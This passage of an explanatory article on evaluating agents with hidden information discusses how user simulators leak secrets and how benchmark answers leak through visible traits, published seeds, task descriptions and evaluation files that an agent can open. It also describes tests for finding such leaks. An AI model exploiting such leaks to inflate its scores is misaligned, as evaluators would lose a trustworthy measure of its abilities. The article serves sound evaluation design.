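Sales under the concession rule, by contrast, averaged nearly twice the list price. Nothing a model could have learned about car dealers would suggest that buyers pay double for leather seats. Lei chose the figures of 2.2 and 1.1 in advance and did not tune them to the simulator, so the comparison is not rigged. But the rule would do badly in a market where hardly anyone pays more than the list price. Much of the gap therefore probably reflects how unusual these buyers are rather than how badly the models bargain.

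The models still had a reason to try a higher price. Their prompt included advice to use the early rounds for an ambitious opening offer, and a refusal would have given them some information about the buyer. An immediate sale at the list price shows only that the buyer would pay at least that much, and because each episode was separate, the models could not learn from one buyer how to treat the next. But the prompt also included a sample reply with an offer of $5,200, which is below cost for more than 90% of the possible bundles and may have pulled prices down.

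Lei also turned off reasoning in the main runs, so the results may understate what the models can do. In a smaller run of 100 episodes, DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned before answering, but it again settled in the first round and earned $5,232 on average. This is some evidence that reasoning alone does not solve the problem, although it comes from one model and few episodes. When a longer prompt warned that quick sales at low prices can reduce profit, DeepSeek V4 Flash's average fell to $4,143.

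A fairer test would give the models some evidence of what buyers in this market pay, such as the past prices available in Bergemann and colleagues' negotiations. If the models still sold at the list price, the case that they bargain badly would be much stronger.

### Scripted buyers and simulated users

PrefBench uses a scripted buyer, and TERMS-Bench uses a scripted counterparty whose moves come from fixed equations. A script that can only accept, refuse, name a price or leave cannot accidentally state its budget. It also applies the same rules to every model tested. But it can respond only in ways its author anticipated, so it is of little use for testing whether an agent asks good questions.

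Many benchmarks therefore use a language model as the *user simulator*, the program that plays the human or the counterparty. The model can answer almost any question in natural language, but it usually has to be given some of the hidden information to do so. It may reveal that information when it shouldn't, contradict its instructions or invent facts.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such simulators make mistakes. GPT-4.1 played the customer in conversations with a customer service agent. Two of the three subjects, airlines and retail, came from an earlier benchmark, τ-bench. Two people reviewed each conversation for the simulated customer's mistakes.

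| Subject | Conversations | Errors that prevented success | Harmless errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline (τ-bench) | 100 | 13% | 34% | 47% |
| Retail (τ-bench) | 50 | 12% | 28% | 40% |
| Telecom (new) | 50 | 6% | 10% | 16% |

An agent that made no mistakes could therefore have succeeded in at most 87% of the airline conversations. The figures cover every kind of error, including unnatural replies and broken instructions, so they are not rates of leakage.

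The simulated telecom customer made fewer errors, probably because it relied less on written instructions. It has a simulated phone with 30 functions and can find out what is wrong only by using them. If the agent asks it to look at the status bar, it calls a function that returns what the bar shows. It cannot reveal that the phone is in airplane mode before it has checked. However, the customer's task also differs from those in τ-bench, so the phone may not explain the whole improvement. With only 50 conversations, the fall in serious errors from six to three could be due to chance.

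### How much a user simulator should know

The most reliable way to keep a simulator from revealing information is to withhold that information from it. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a test of errands such as ordering food and booking trips. The agent has to learn the preferences of 56 invented users from records of their earlier conversations and purchases. One user, for example, remarks that fruit teas have become too sweet and only watermelon still tastes refreshing, so the agent should choose watermelon from then on.

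The simulator that plays this user has no information about watermelon, only a list of requests to make. If the agent asks about tastes, the simulator answers with something like "whatever" or "you decide", and it accepts any suggestion that meets the conditions stated in the request. Only the evaluator checks whether the order suits the user.

This prevents leaks but makes the user less realistic. A real customer would complain about the wrong tea, and the agent could learn from the complaint. The agent also gains nothing by asking which flavour the user wants, even though the question is sensible. Chen and colleagues partly make up for this by writing the missing answer in advance for some tasks. In one, the user drinks strong coffee in the morning but only weak coffee in the afternoon, and orders a coffee before a meeting without giving the time. If the agent asks, the simulator replies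 that the meeting is in the afternoon. Anthropic's models averaged 27% on tasks like these, compared with 46% on ordinary ones.

In *MultiVerse*, a benchmark by Yang, Gun and colleagues (2026), the simulator has the missing facts but gives them only when the agent asks directly. For example, an agent answering an email about moving a family dinner might have to ask for the user's preferred time because no calendar or message contains it. The simulator does not answer questions beyond its list of hidden facts, so the agent cannot use it as a substitute for searching the user's email.

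Human reviewers found no breach of the simulator's rules in 97 of 100 conversations. This result is not directly comparable with τ-bench's, which looks much worse, because the reviewers checked a narrower set of rules. The agents were a bigger problem than the simulator. In tasks that required a question to the user, they ended 29.5% of attempts without asking one.

Agents can also get facts by guessing, because the simulator's rules allow it to correct a wrong value that the agent states, as long as the agent can still change what it has done. For example, an agent can propose seven o'clock and wait for a correction. This is realistic, since people do correct wrong guesses, but a correct final answer therefore does not prove that the agent recognised what it did not know.

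Refusals can also leak information. If a simulator answers an unrelated question with "I'd rather not discuss my budget yet", it reveals that there is a budget to ask about. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) describes a simulated user whose refusals must not contain such hints. A language model judges by meaning whether a question matches a hidden item, so an agent can ask about the budget without using that word. The simulator then releases only the matching item.

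*MEMAUDIT* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets simulated users reveal hidden traits in conversation but keeps those traits out of the tasks. Each of the 50 simulated users has 31 hidden traits, and each trait has a task in which it can come up. In one task, a user asks for help deciding whether to pay off a loan early. The request doesn't mention the user's strong wish to keep enough cash for emergencies, but the user's replies show it. Before any agent sees a task, a separate language model reads only the task and rejects or rewrites it if the trait is apparent.

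After the conversations, another model tries to reconstruct the traits from whatever the agent stored in its memory. With three common memory systems, reconstruction scored only 0.61–0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, even when that model could see everything in storage. Yet agents completed about 99.9% of the tasks even without memory. A high completion rate, like a high deal rate, evidently does not show that an agent has learned anything about the other party.

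Ma and colleagues also checked whether their boundary hid too much. Using a language model as the judge, they blamed an overly reserved simulator for only 3–5 of the 1,550 traits with these three systems, and a task that gave the trait no chance to come up for another 43–45. People checked some of the model's judgments on the more basic question of whether the user had disclosed the trait, and agreed with 83% of them.

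### One model playing both sides

Some simulations have no boundary between the parties, because a single language model writes the whole conversation and knows both sides' secrets. Zhou, Su and colleagues (2024), in *Is this the real life?*, tested how much this changes the results. They used GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, which newer models have long since replaced, and compared three arrangements:

- One model writes both parts with full knowledge.
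- Two separate agents each know only their own goals and secrets.
- Two separate agents also know each other's goals and secrets.

When one model wrote both parts, the characters achieved their goals more often than separate agents with private information did. In negotiations over second-hand goods, the single model reached a deal 94% of the time and the separate agents 30%. In another task, two strangers at a party had to find out which friend they had in common. On average, the single model named the right friend 13% of the way through the conversation, and the separate agents 39%.

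The results for separate agents that know each other's secrets help explain these gaps. In the common-friend task, these agents did about as well as the single model, so the single model's advantage came from knowing the answer. In the price negotiations, they did clearly worse than the single model even though they had the same information. The single model's control over both characters seems to have mattered here, because it can make the buyer give way to reach a deal, whereas separate agents sometimes walk away.

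Training on such conversations reproduces the problem. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on 1,252 conversations that one model had written alone, then had it play separate agents with private information. Its deal rate rose to 93%, but it hardly improved at finding the common friend. It had learned to agree readily and to name a friend early, but it lacked the knowledge that made early guesses correct in the training conversations. A high deal rate after such training is therefore poor evidence of negotiating skill.

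Zhou and colleagues recommend that every study report what each simulated party could see. For one well-known study, they had to read the program's code to find out.

### Leaks outside the conversation

A simulator can follow all its rules while the hidden variable leaks in some other way. Visible traits may predict it. In PrefBench, the buyer's income band determines the average of the reservation-price level from which the baseline is calculated:

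| Income | Average level | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Under $60,000 | $6,800 | $850 |
| $60,000–100,000 | $9,200 | $1,100 |
| $100,000–180,000 | $12,800 | $1,400 |
| Over $180,000 | $17,200 | $1,700 |

Differences between income bands account for roughly 85% of the variation in this level, yet the prompt tells the seller to treat the buyer's profile as weak evidence. Real sellers also guess what customers can afford from signs of wealth, so using this clue is legitimate. But a high score doesn't prove that the agent learned from the buyer's replies, because a fixed price for each income band might have done nearly as well.

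Lei also published PrefBench's code, its main parameters and the seed (123) for its test buyers. A seed is the starting number for a random number generator. The same program with the same seed produces the same results, so anyone with the complete program could recreate the 7,500 buyers, including their hidden traits. Publication lets other researchers check the work, but it also lets a developer tune a seller to these particular buyers, and later models may be trained on the files. GPT-5's modest gain from having the equations in TERMS-Bench suggests that even general knowledge of a simulator can help.

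The task description may contain the answer. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) reports that, in tests where a model has to find the faulty file in a software project, 31.7% of the descriptions included the file's name or path word for word. The rate was 28.6% in a matched set of other bug reports. People who report bugs evidently often name the file, so the benchmark's designers did not introduce an unusual flaw. But a model could solve these tasks partly by copying the file's name from the description.

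Behaviour can also reveal an unstated preference. *Ask Now, Use Later* (2026) tests whether an agent can learn a user's rules in earlier sessions and apply them later. One of its authors checked the material for 100 rules. None of the earlier sessions stated or strongly implied a preference, but in 19 cases a choice that fitted the preference came up at least twice, which a search for forbidden words would have missed.

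An agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to open the evaluation files, so the designer has to store them where the agent has no access.

### Checking the boundary

A designer can test for many of these leaks by asking a model to guess the hidden variable from the first prompt alone. *Why Bother Me Again?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test for a benchmark about how people like an assistant to behave, such as how much it explains and when it asks for permission. The benchmark's four simulated users are based on characters from the television series *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, so a model that recognised a character might know that person's habits without learning them from the test.

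A model that knew who the characters were guessed 53.2% of their preferences correctly, compared with 45.2% by chance. After Li, Chen and colleagues replaced the names, workplaces and places, the figure fell to 46.4%. Chance is the right comparison here because the designers wanted the first prompt to reveal nothing about the preferences. In PrefBench, a good guesser should beat chance by using the buyer's income, so the designer first has to decide how much the visible traits should reveal.

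Testing the agent with no information about the hidden variable and again with the true value also helps show how many of its failures come from missing information. Without any memory of the user, the models in Li, Chen and colleagues' test chose the preferred behaviour 49.6% of the time. When told the preference, they chose it at least 96% of the time, so almost all of their failures without memory were due to not knowing it. In VitaBench 2.0, DeepSeek's and Anthropic's models completed only 51–53% of the tasks even when they had the user's true preferences, so many of their failures there had little to do with hidden information.

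Shuffling the hidden values can distinguish a leak from a permitted clue. The designer takes many episodes in which everything visible at the start is the same, and compares the model's first offers with the buyers' hidden valuations. The designer then randomly reassigns the valuations many times, repeating the comparison each time. If the first offers match the real valuations better than nearly all the shuffled ones, the model has information it should not have. For example, if half the buyers value an item at 100 and half at 60, the model's average first offer should be about the same for both groups. Averages of 85 for the first group and 70 for the second would suggest a leak.

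A simpler version doesn't need a model. The designer changes only the hidden valuation and has the program write the first prompt again. The two prompts should match character for character. This check finds mistakes in how the program builds prompts, but not leaks through files or training data. From the second round on, the prompts can differ without a leak, because buyers with different valuations respond differently.

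Removing leaky tasks can change what a benchmark measures. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* left out every pair of bug reports in which either report named the file, about half of the pairs. The remaining benchmark descriptions averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those left out. A model's score on the remaining tasks therefore also reflects how well it handles short descriptions.

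A designer can guard against memorised or tuned answers by creating new buyers from a private seed. This protects against a seller tuned to the 7,500 published buyers. The new buyers would still follow the published equations, so protecting against a seller tuned to those equations would also require changing the parameters and keeping the new values private. If buyers in a new version of PrefBench paid between 80% and 120% of the list price, the concession rule would probably lose much of its advantage, while a seller that learned from replies should adapt.

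Private tests are harder for outsiders to check. Yang and colleagues divided MultiVerse into 396 tasks that other researchers can use and 400 hidden ones. Only the lead author and the contractors who built the hidden tasks have had access to them, and a nonprofit will run new models on them. Researchers can look for mistakes in the open tasks but have to trust that the hidden ones are equally sound.
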